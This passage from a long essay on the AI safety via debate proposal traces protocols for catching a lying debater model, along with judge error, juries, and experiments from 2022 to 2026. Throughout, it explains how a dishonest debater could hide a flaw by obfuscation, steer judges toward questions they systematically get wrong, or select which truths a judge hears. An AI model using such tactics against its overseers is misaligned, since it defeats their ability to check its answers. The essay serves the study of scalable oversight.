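In formal logic the result is exact. Let F be false, and let A be a statement that neither debater can settle. Alice claims "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of her claims is false: "A" if A is false, and "if A, then F" if A is true. She then supports each claim with two others, using two more unsettled statements, B and C.

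| If | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | if B, then A |
| A is false and B is false | if (if B, then A), then A |
| A is true and C is true | if C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true and C is false | if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

After ten levels there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, and one is false. Alice doesn't know which one, so cross-examining her couldn't reveal it.

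Counting errors can be hidden in a similar way. When Alice miscounted the primes below 16, Bob won because he knew the true count for every part of the range. Suppose instead that the debaters know the exact total for a very large range but can only estimate the counts for its parts, unless a part is tiny. Alice adds 8 to the total, spreads the excess over the two halves, and keeps dividing until there are about a million tiny parts. Bob has to guess which half to dispute each time. Only about 8 of the million parts have a wrong count, so he reaches one of them in only about 1 of every 131,000 debates.

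Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, not everything in PSPACE or NEXP. MA is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may use randomness and occasionally make a mistake. A debate would then settle only questions that the debaters could also settle by writing out the whole proof for somebody to check.

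This would exclude much of what experts know. A physicist may be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. The physicist could also miss the flaw in an opponent's long argument, because the argument doesn't follow the way physicists think. Barnes and Christiano expected AI models to have knowledge like this, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

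### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, avoided obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out their arguments in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, one debater writes down every step, and the judge checks only the step that the other debater disputes. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

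Alice now has to write out a division for every number in an interval that she claims contains no factor, instead of leaving Bob to look for one. If x has 617 digits, that comes to roughly 10^308 divisions, so she can't state her false argument. Bob's proof that x is composite is short enough to write out.

The drawback is that every honest argument must be written out too, so debates are no longer short, as they were in the 2018 proposal. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors later gave the example of a debate about a large change to a computer program. The debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

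The 2023 method also covers human judgments that vary. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its methods are flawed. The debater predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, the judge polls people, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

With judgments like these, the number needed from humans depends on how sensitive the argument is to small changes in them. If changing the probability of every judgment by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ, the number of human judgments grows with the square of K. K can be as large as the number of steps, because small errors can add up over a long argument, as they do in an amplification tree.

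### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) brings back short debates by giving the critic an easier task. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
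2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She divides the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true from the answers to the subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one combination with these probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns his probability minus the result. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
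6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
7. At the bottom, a human judgment of a leaf question takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so the human judgment counts most.

Suppose the claim is that a drug works, which counts as true if most of 99 studies are sound and support it. 66 of the studies meet both conditions. Alice says "yes". Human judges can assess a single study, so she has to divide the claim only once. With ρ at 4, the opening reward is 1/16, and the weights are 1/4 for the next round and 1 for the human judgment. The table gives Alice's average rewards if she tells the truth and always picks the study on which Bob is most wrong.

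| Bob's strategy | Opening | After the division | Human judgment | Total for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives true probabilities throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Denies the claim, then assesses the studies truthfully | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim and enough studies to match | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the last row, Bob has to make the majority fail in every draw, so at least 17 of the 66 good studies must come out as bad each time. He must therefore give at least one good study a 26 percent chance of being bad. Alice picks that study and the human judge confirms that it is good, so Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start.

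Suppose Alice lies. She divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives a probability of 10 percent to each of the ten combinations with a single false subclaim. The main claim is false in every draw, as he said it would be. Alice must now pick a subclaim, which Bob considers 90 percent likely to be true, and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. "Too high" also averages zero.

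The example also shows why Bob gives probabilities to combinations of subclaims. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent and gave each a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 35 percent, which would contradict his opinion of the main claim. Barnes and Christiano had the same difficulty in their trials when honest debaters knew that one of two claims was false but not which one.

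### What the theorems guarantee

Bob's answer to the obfuscated argument would work just as well against some honest ones. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 subclaims are all true, and they are. Bob can falsely say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice gains very little by exposing him.

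The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors tend to occur together. If the conclusion holds only when all 100 subclaims are true, ρ is 100. If it holds only when a majority are true, and two-thirds of them are, ρ is 4, however many subclaims there are.

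Completeness means that an honest Alice can defend a correct answer. If she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable at every step, she can earn on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, where d is the number of times she divides a claim. With ρ at 4 and d at 3, this is 1/256. Soundness means that Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

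s/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where s is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an Alice with delicate or obfuscated arguments still gains nothing by lying.

The equilibrium theorem combines the two guarantees for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy to fit hers. In every such equilibrium, or close approximation to one, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This requires that her knowledge and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With ε at 1 percent and the same ρ and d, she is right on more than 95 percent of questions, provided each condition fails on at most one question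 in 25,600.

The proof of soundness starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice can tell on average whether a combination came from Bob's probabilities or from the truth, the proof adjusts his probabilities to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, Alice can no longer tell the two apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him.

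His size is also a problem, because it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. That factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and a billion billion for 20.

The main theorem in the first preprint, of June 2025, contained an error about conditional and marginal probabilities. In that version, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, which is a conditional probability. A marginal probability is the overall chance that the subclaim is true, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose two subclaims are true, but Bob gives the first a 1 percent chance of being false and is certain that the second is false exactly when the first is. His estimate for the second, conditional on the first being false, is then as wrong as it could be, but his marginal estimate is off by only 1 percentage point. The corrected version of July 2026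 defines stability by marginal probabilities.

### Does this solve the problem of 2020?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the first version to other AI safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied. Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and noted that it didn't solve the original examples. A judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate.

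Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that the problem is rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the physics trials may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that can detect when debaters would quickly spot a flaw if there were one. For example, mathematicians who know the relevant theory can often tell at once whether a step in a proof is right, but nobody can tell at a glance which interval contains a factor.

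Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows, so the guarantee fails if she is a much stronger model. If she knew where the flaw was and he didn't, she could pick the subclaims on which his estimates were wrong. Irving said in the same discussion that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from.

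### Rejecting delicate arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may then object that the argument is too delicate, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and she defends her answer to it in the same way. A human judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

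Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support her claim, and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at most 49 of the papers really support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob has no idea which papers are bad, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26 percent chance of picking one she is wrong about.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, one bad paper among those 50 would overturn the majority. A random pick might find it only one time in 50, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject the argument instead.

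The measure of delicacy is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, choosing the weights with the smallest sum that still gives every sensitive block a total of at least 1. That sum is the sensitivity.

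| Alice's argument | Weight on each subclaim she relies on | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim; a majority is enough | 1/17 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim; a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 1 | 99 |

Li and colleagues give the sensitivity of a two-thirds majority as 4 when the number of papers is large. This is the same number as ρ in the definition of stability, and they show that sensitivity and stability are equivalent.

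Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d divisions, the probability of ending at a wrong answer that a human can recognize is at least 1/ρ^d.

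With 99 subclaims per division and three divisions, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions. If the sensitivity is 4 at every step, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Running 293 debates raises the probability to at least 99 percent.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument always wins. If her answer is wrong, Bob's method has at least a fixed chance of catching her whatever she tries, so he doesn't have to adapt to her strategy. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate it holds only on average, so Alice could be dishonest about a small share of questions in equilibrium.

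### The limit for black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside. To make the result as strong as possible, they combine Bob and the judge into one honest checker that can see Alice's whole tree. The proof assumes that the leaf questions are all different and that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step. If the checker consults human judgment m times, some other possible set of human judgments would reverse the conclusion, but the checker would detect the difference with probability at most m/ρ^d.

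High sensitivity guarantees that there is a set of leaf questions the checker is unlikely to ask about, and the alternative judgments differ only on those questions. To be right at least 90 percent of the time, the checker must consult human judgment at least 0.8 × ρ^d times, which is 52 times if ρ is 4 and d is 3. Bob's predictions of what people would say count towards this number. The limit therefore also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because Bob examines the whole argument before the judge checks a single step.

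A better protocol would have to drop one of the assumptions. Complexity theorists have much stronger ways of checking proofs when they can use the code of the algorithm that defines a correct answer, but nobody has the code for human judgment. Li and colleagues also wonder whether Bob could do more in a protocol that used his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their own protocol only requires him to understand how her argument fits together.

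### True claims that lose

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and support the claim, the claim is true by the agreed rule. Alice may know this and be able to defend every paper, but she still loses. She also loses with a mathematical proof that has 99 necessary steps if the protocol accepts a sensitivity of at most 4. Alice can win only if the claim is true and she can find a sturdy argument for it, so her defeat doesn't show that the claim is false.

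A claim can survive the failure of one argument for it. If x is composite, at least three-quarters of the possible starting numbers for the Miller–Rabin test will show it, and anyone can repeat the test with other numbers. If 75 of 99 runs show that x is composite and one would be enough, all 75 would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, and the sensitivity is 1. But Alice also has to show that the test is reliable, which takes a proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check formal proofs of the mathematical subclaims and using debate to settle those that rest on uncertain evidence.

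Alice can also look for several independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim and take a majority vote. With enough pieces, this makes a delicate argument stable. But like a vote among copies of one model, it works only if the pieces don't share a fault. The protocol can't check for shared faults, and if there is one, soundness no longer protects the judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

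In prover-estimator debate, too, a debater can win without knowing the truth. Each of the ten subclaims in the obfuscated argument is either true or false, so Bob's 90 percent isn't the right answer for any of them, but it is good enough because Alice can't improve on it. The same can happen with whole questions. Suppose Alice can't tell 1,000 questions apart, and the answer to 700 of them is "yes". Bob can say 70 percent every time, and she gains nothing on average by calling this too high or too low. Her best answer for the opening reward is always "yes", which is wrong 300 times. Peirce would say that inquiry into those questions isn't finished, but the debate has reached an equilibrium and will stay there unless the debaters become able to tell the questions apart.

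## True for which judge? Error and missing evidence at the bottom of the argument

Every protocol so far ends with a person answering a leaf question, and the proofs count that answer as correct. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the AI system's work as a computation M with access to an oracle H, a black box that answers any question M sends it in one step. Here H is human judgment, and M(H) is the answer M would reach if somebody ran all of it and H answered every question that came up. Under the theorems' conditions, honest debaters can lead the judge to M(H) without anybody running all of M, but whether M(H) is true depends on H.

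M can deal with random errors by asking H the same question several times, but repetition doesn't reveal an error that H makes every time. If H always calls 15 prime, the winning answer to how many primes are below 16 is seven, and the equilibrium is stable even though the answer is false.

Researchers who work on debate know that it depends on sound human judgments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among its assumptions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that existing protocols assume a single person can judge every subquestion correctly. They expect some subquestions in AI safety research to remain so hard that experts disagree. Splitting up a question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but how often they do is an open question.

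### Why the proofs must allow any oracle

Since nobody has the code for human judgment, the proofs have to work whatever H is. Complexity theorists say that such a proof relativizes.

In 1990, complexity theorists showed that a polynomial-time checker who tosses coins can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of a single prover, even though the prover may be dishonest. The method turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The checker can then substitute numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 7 and 12, and test the prover's claims there. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so a point chosen at random from a million exposes a false claim at least 99,999 times in 100,000.

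Now suppose that part of the formula is a human judgment, "study x is sound", where two binary digits pick out one of four studies. A judge can assess study 01 or study 11, but the method also requires an answer for the digits 7 and 12, which don't correspond to any study. If the judge guessed, the guesses would almost certainly not fit one polynomial. Complexity theorists have also proved that with an oracle that answers at random, a single prover is no longer enough for every problem solvable with polynomial memory.

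Two competing debaters are enough because the 2018 proof relativizes, meaning it holds whether the final question is settled by calculation or by asking a person. Competing debaters also work for NEXP, the larger class that allows proofs of exponential length. Two cooperating provers who can't communicate can settle those problems for a checker whose procedure is open to view, but if the checker relies on a black box, the known method uses two opponents who can cross-examine each other. Relativizing is only a minimum requirement, since an oracle for human judgment represents the limits of people's intuition but not those of the debaters.

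A proof that holds for every oracle also holds for mistaken ones. This generality lets the theorems apply to people, but it also means they can't show that people are right, which requires evidence about the people themselves.

### A judge who believes Newton

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds per century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that Newton's theory didn't account for all of this movement, and later work put the unexplained part at 43 arcseconds per century.

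Suppose the question is how large a shift the Sun and the known planets cause. Alice gives the correct answer, 575, and Bob says 532. The judge settles every leaf question using Newtonian mechanics.

| Cause | Alice | Bob | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of Venus | 278 | 278 | 278 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 154 | 154 | 154 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pull of the other planets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
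| The Sun's gravity alone | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 575 | 532 | 532 |

The debaters disagree only about the Sun. In Newton's theory, a planet orbiting a perfectly round Sun, with nothing else nearby, traces the same ellipse forever, so the judge answers 0 and Bob wins.

More rounds would not help Alice, because the judge's answer is 0 for every part of the century, however she divides it. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so her 43 arcseconds come to roughly 0.1 per orbit. Nine rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to one orbit, and the judge's answer for that orbit would still be 0. Debaters who train with this judge will therefore learn to say 532.

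A different theory at the leaf changes the outcome. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, the Sun's gravity alone turns the orbit on each circuit by an angle of

6πGM/(a(1 − e²)c²),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a the orbit's average radius (half its long axis), e a measure of how far it is from a circle, and c the speed of light. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits make 43. With a judge who uses this formula, the same debate ends at 575 in the same number of rounds.

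A new observation can also change the outcome, but it has to bear on the leaf in dispute. Telling the Newtonian judge that astronomers have measured 575 arcseconds shows that 532 leaves something out, but not what. Le Verrier suggested unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. The guess was sensible, because in 1846 he had predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. In a debate about the missing 43 arcseconds, a debater who argued for Vulcan would have beaten one who argued that gravity works differently near the Sun. The judge needed observations that the two explanations predicted differently. Searches for Vulcan kept failing, and during the eclipse of 1919 astronomers found that the Sun bends starlight by about the amount Einstein had predicted, twice the Newtonian figure.

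### Errors in unknown places

Only one of the Newtonian judge's answers was wrong, but it decided the debate. If H makes such errors, M has to avoid them by asking different questions, which is hard when nobody knows where the errors are. In 2025 UK AISI proposed a protocol for this situation, which assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ and lets the debater who attacks a claim decide where the errors might be.

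1. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to defeat it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones the oracle may get wrong. The marked questions may make up no more than a share ε of those drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the oracle, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's argument needs all five of its answers to support her, Bob marks one of them and wins. If she relies on a majority of 21 sound studies, he can reverse ten of the answers, but eleven still support her. If the assumption about ε is true, the set of questions the oracle really gets wrong is one that Bob could have marked. An argument that holds whichever set he marks therefore holds despite the oracle's real errors. With debaters of unlimited power, Alice can win exactly when she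 has such an argument.

Bob can't write out a rule that covers every possible question, so UK AISI suggests taking a snapshot of him at the start, nicknamed Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The protocol resets Cliff each time so that one answer can't influence the next, and tests him on sample questions from μ to make sure he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. UK AISI is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

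The harder problem is choosing μ. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people ordinarily face, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose people are wrong about 1 percent of ordinary questions. If debates never make any question more than five times as common as it is in ordinary life, people will be wrong on at most 5 percent of the questions they get. But if debaters can make some questions a hundred times as common, people could be wrong on every question that reaches the judge. In a debate without Bob's markings, a low error rate in ordinary life then doesn't guarantee a low error rate for the judge.

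The natural distribution causes the opposite problem with Bob's markings. A question that almost never comes up in ordinary life uses almost none of Bob's allowance, so he can mark a whole unfamiliar subject. One reader of the proposal gave the example of an oracle that knows whether any program halts. If the debate is about one program, and μ gives equal weight to all programs, Bob can mark every question that bears on that program. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. The protocol stays safe, but it can't settle anything new. The example assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

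The induced distribution limits Bob more tightly, and a developer can observe it by recording what the debaters ask. But nobody can determine the judge's error rate from that record. There is also less reason to expect the rate to be low, since the debaters may have learned to ask those questions because of how the judge answers them.

The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers to check judgments against. One reply was to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time, and see how often the quick judgments were wrong. This finds the errors that care would remove, but it would not have found the Newtonian judge's error, since any team of astronomers in 1880 would also have answered 0. The other reply was to raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on its intended work, then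 lower it slightly. That makes ε as large as the work allows, but it doesn't show how often judges are wrong. The person who suggested this option conceded that it "isn't amazing".

### Questions without an answer key

Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and the nature of philosophy, discussed this difficulty with Irving online in 2025. Dai worried that debates would confront people with kinds of questions they had never considered. People might give confused answers or need philosophical reasoning, which is slow. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the debaters' questions differ too much from familiar ones. He also suggested replacing some human judgments with formal definitions, which people could first check against familiar cases.

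Dai doubted that people could quickly become confident in a formal definition of anything philosophical. In decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, proposals that initially looked good have turned out to be flawed. Irving answered that a theory can be wrong and still be useful, like Newton's. Dai expected a disaster if debates about physics were judged by Newton's theory instead of by humans, especially with adversaries around.

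Irving replied that people often know roughly where a theory stops being reliable, even if they don't have the better theory. A debater can then argue that the theory doesn't settle the question. In the Mercury debate, Alice could have said in 1880 that astronomers had tested Newton's theory well on the outer planets but couldn't explain 43 arcseconds near the Sun. A judge who accepted this would have answered "unsettled" instead of 532. But debaters who know the better theory can't get its answers accepted. Irving conceded that this approach works only if people can manage without those answers, and that it would fail if, for example, competition among AI systems rewarded whoever had the perfect theory.

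I find it hard to see how this reply carries over to philosophy.

Astronomers learned where Newton's theory failed by comparing it with what they saw through telescopes. In ethics, people mostly compare a theory with their intuitions about cases. When the two conflict, the mistake may be in the intuition. Irving thought decision theory was much like physics before Einstein, with known cases where the older theories fail and several rival replacements. Dai thought decision theory was far more confusing than that.

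Dai also thought that where philosophers end up depends on where they start. People accept wrong arguments and are then hard to dissuade. The split of Western philosophy into analytic and continental traditions seemed to be an example. Dai hoped that people could still make progress if left to themselves, but doubted that the process would withstand much pressure from systems trained to win arguments.

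A third participant distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no independent answer, and put ethics and much of decision theory in the second group. On this view, disagreement in ethics isn't a technical failure of debate, because there is no fact for the judge to get wrong. But the outcome still depends on the judge. If two judges have different moral intuitions, debate can settle on a different answer for each, so a developer who trains a system with one of them is also choosing between their answers.

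### More than one judge

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards questions that the judge systematically gets wrong, and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but it can make matters worse if they share a bias.

Suppose each juror has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of 11 jurors is then right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But on a question where a common bias reduces each juror's chance to 40 percent, the majority of 11 is right only about 25 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2 percent. Debaters who want to win have a reason to look for questions on which jurors share such a bias.

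Correlation also limits what a jury can gain. *SLMJury*, a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this.

 In *SLMJury* (2026), the variance of a panel's error is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r]/K,

where K is the number of judges, e the error rate of each and r the average correlation between their errors. A panel is therefore worth K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent judges. If r is 0.44, nine judges are worth about two, and no number of judges is worth more than 1/r, or about 2.3. Correlated errors of this kind are the subject of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which concludes that they undermine panels of language models.

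The benefit of using a panel of models varies. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, but in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), juries of openly available models that deliberated before voting scored 10.8 to 15.4 points higher than their best member at evaluating reasoning. But a jury of astronomers from every country would not have helped with the Mercury question in 1880, because they had all learned the same mechanics.

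A jury also can't turn a disagreement about values into a measurement. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgment and contested values as separate weaknesses in human supervision. If jurors differ because some have misread the evidence, a vote may correct for the error, but if they differ over how much extra waiting time is acceptable for a cheaper railway, it only records which view has more supporters on that jury.

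### Letting the judge look

When debaters can appeal only to what the judge already believes, debate resembles Peirce's a priori method, in which people talk until an opinion seems agreeable to reason. The resemblance is incomplete because some of the judge's beliefs come from experience, and debaters may know of observations that the judge has never heard of. In 1915, Einstein explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. A debater could have argued for his explanation that year without any new measurement, if the judge was willing to question Newton's theory. The leaf questions could have been about arithmetic and the astronomers' records, and a Newtonian judge could have answered them.

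If the existing evidence isn't enough, debaters can propose an experiment and the judge can order it. The formal theory already allows for this. Its proofs work for any oracle, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the oracle may represent search results or sensor observations as well as human judgment. Debate can then help by narrowing a large disagreement to one measurement. A judge who can't assess general relativity as a whole can still ask for photographs of the stars near the Sun at the next eclipse.

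This gives debate what Peirce thought the a priori method lacked, a source of belief that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Physical evidence may also help judges in practice. In a trial with detective stories, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people who explained their verdict by physical evidence named the culprit 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for others. But better judges may be more likely to look for such evidence.

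Somebody still has to interpret the observations. During an eclipse in 1878, two experienced American astronomers each reported seeing Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. AI judges can make similar mistakes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false claim from an earlier check could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence itself. Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which truths the judge hears.

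For many questions, a judge also can't get a measurement in time. No one can now find out how often King Harold sneezed, and a developer who needs thousands of debates for training can't wait ten years each time to see how a transit system turns out.

For some questions, the decisive experiment is too dangerous to run. Bowkis and colleagues observe that physicists believed in the ether until the Michelson-Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up. Physicists could safely be wrong for decades because their hypotheses were easy to test and a mistaken theory of light did little harm. But nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI system would cause a catastrophe if given the chance, because the test would require giving it that chance.

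## Do judges end nearer the truth? Experiments from 2022 to 2026

Researchers can measure a judge's errors by staging debates about questions whose answers they already know. They compare how often the judge picks the right answer with and without a debate. In the experiments below, the researchers don't use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, who are usually language models following written instructions.

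Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. Experimenters normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be correct half the time.

### A text that the judge can't see

The first experiments, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, tried debates of one or two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions. These debates didn't make judges more accurate, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters use a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)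 notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same arrangement with language models as debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those.

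| Help the judge received | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human judges came close to the 90 percent that the OpenAI team had aimed for in its 2019 physics debates. But here the debaters supplied evidence as well as arguments, and the judge had marked quotations that neither side could fake.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested more kinds of task, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges also did better with debate than when they answered the question alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage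 for the judge.

### Is the judge better than the model alone?

A consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. Real models are often right much more than half the time, so a person who accepts all their answers may do well. An overseer is useful only if they can do better than that person, mostly by noticing when the model is wrong.

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would raise the score even if nobody caught the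 model's mistakes, and the gain would shrink as models learned what people know.

They then ran their own experiment with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly, and the participants knew it was usually right. They scored 55 percent before talking to it and 71 percent afterwards, still below the model's 75 percent.

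Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. However, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. One reason may be that two-sided arguments made people less willing to follow the model in general, which helps when the model is wrong but can lower accuracy when it is right.

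In a second experiment, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), applies these negative results only to the simple methods tested, none of which was a full debate with several rounds of replies.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often start with beliefs about the subject. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific COVID-19 claims were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could cite reference sources.

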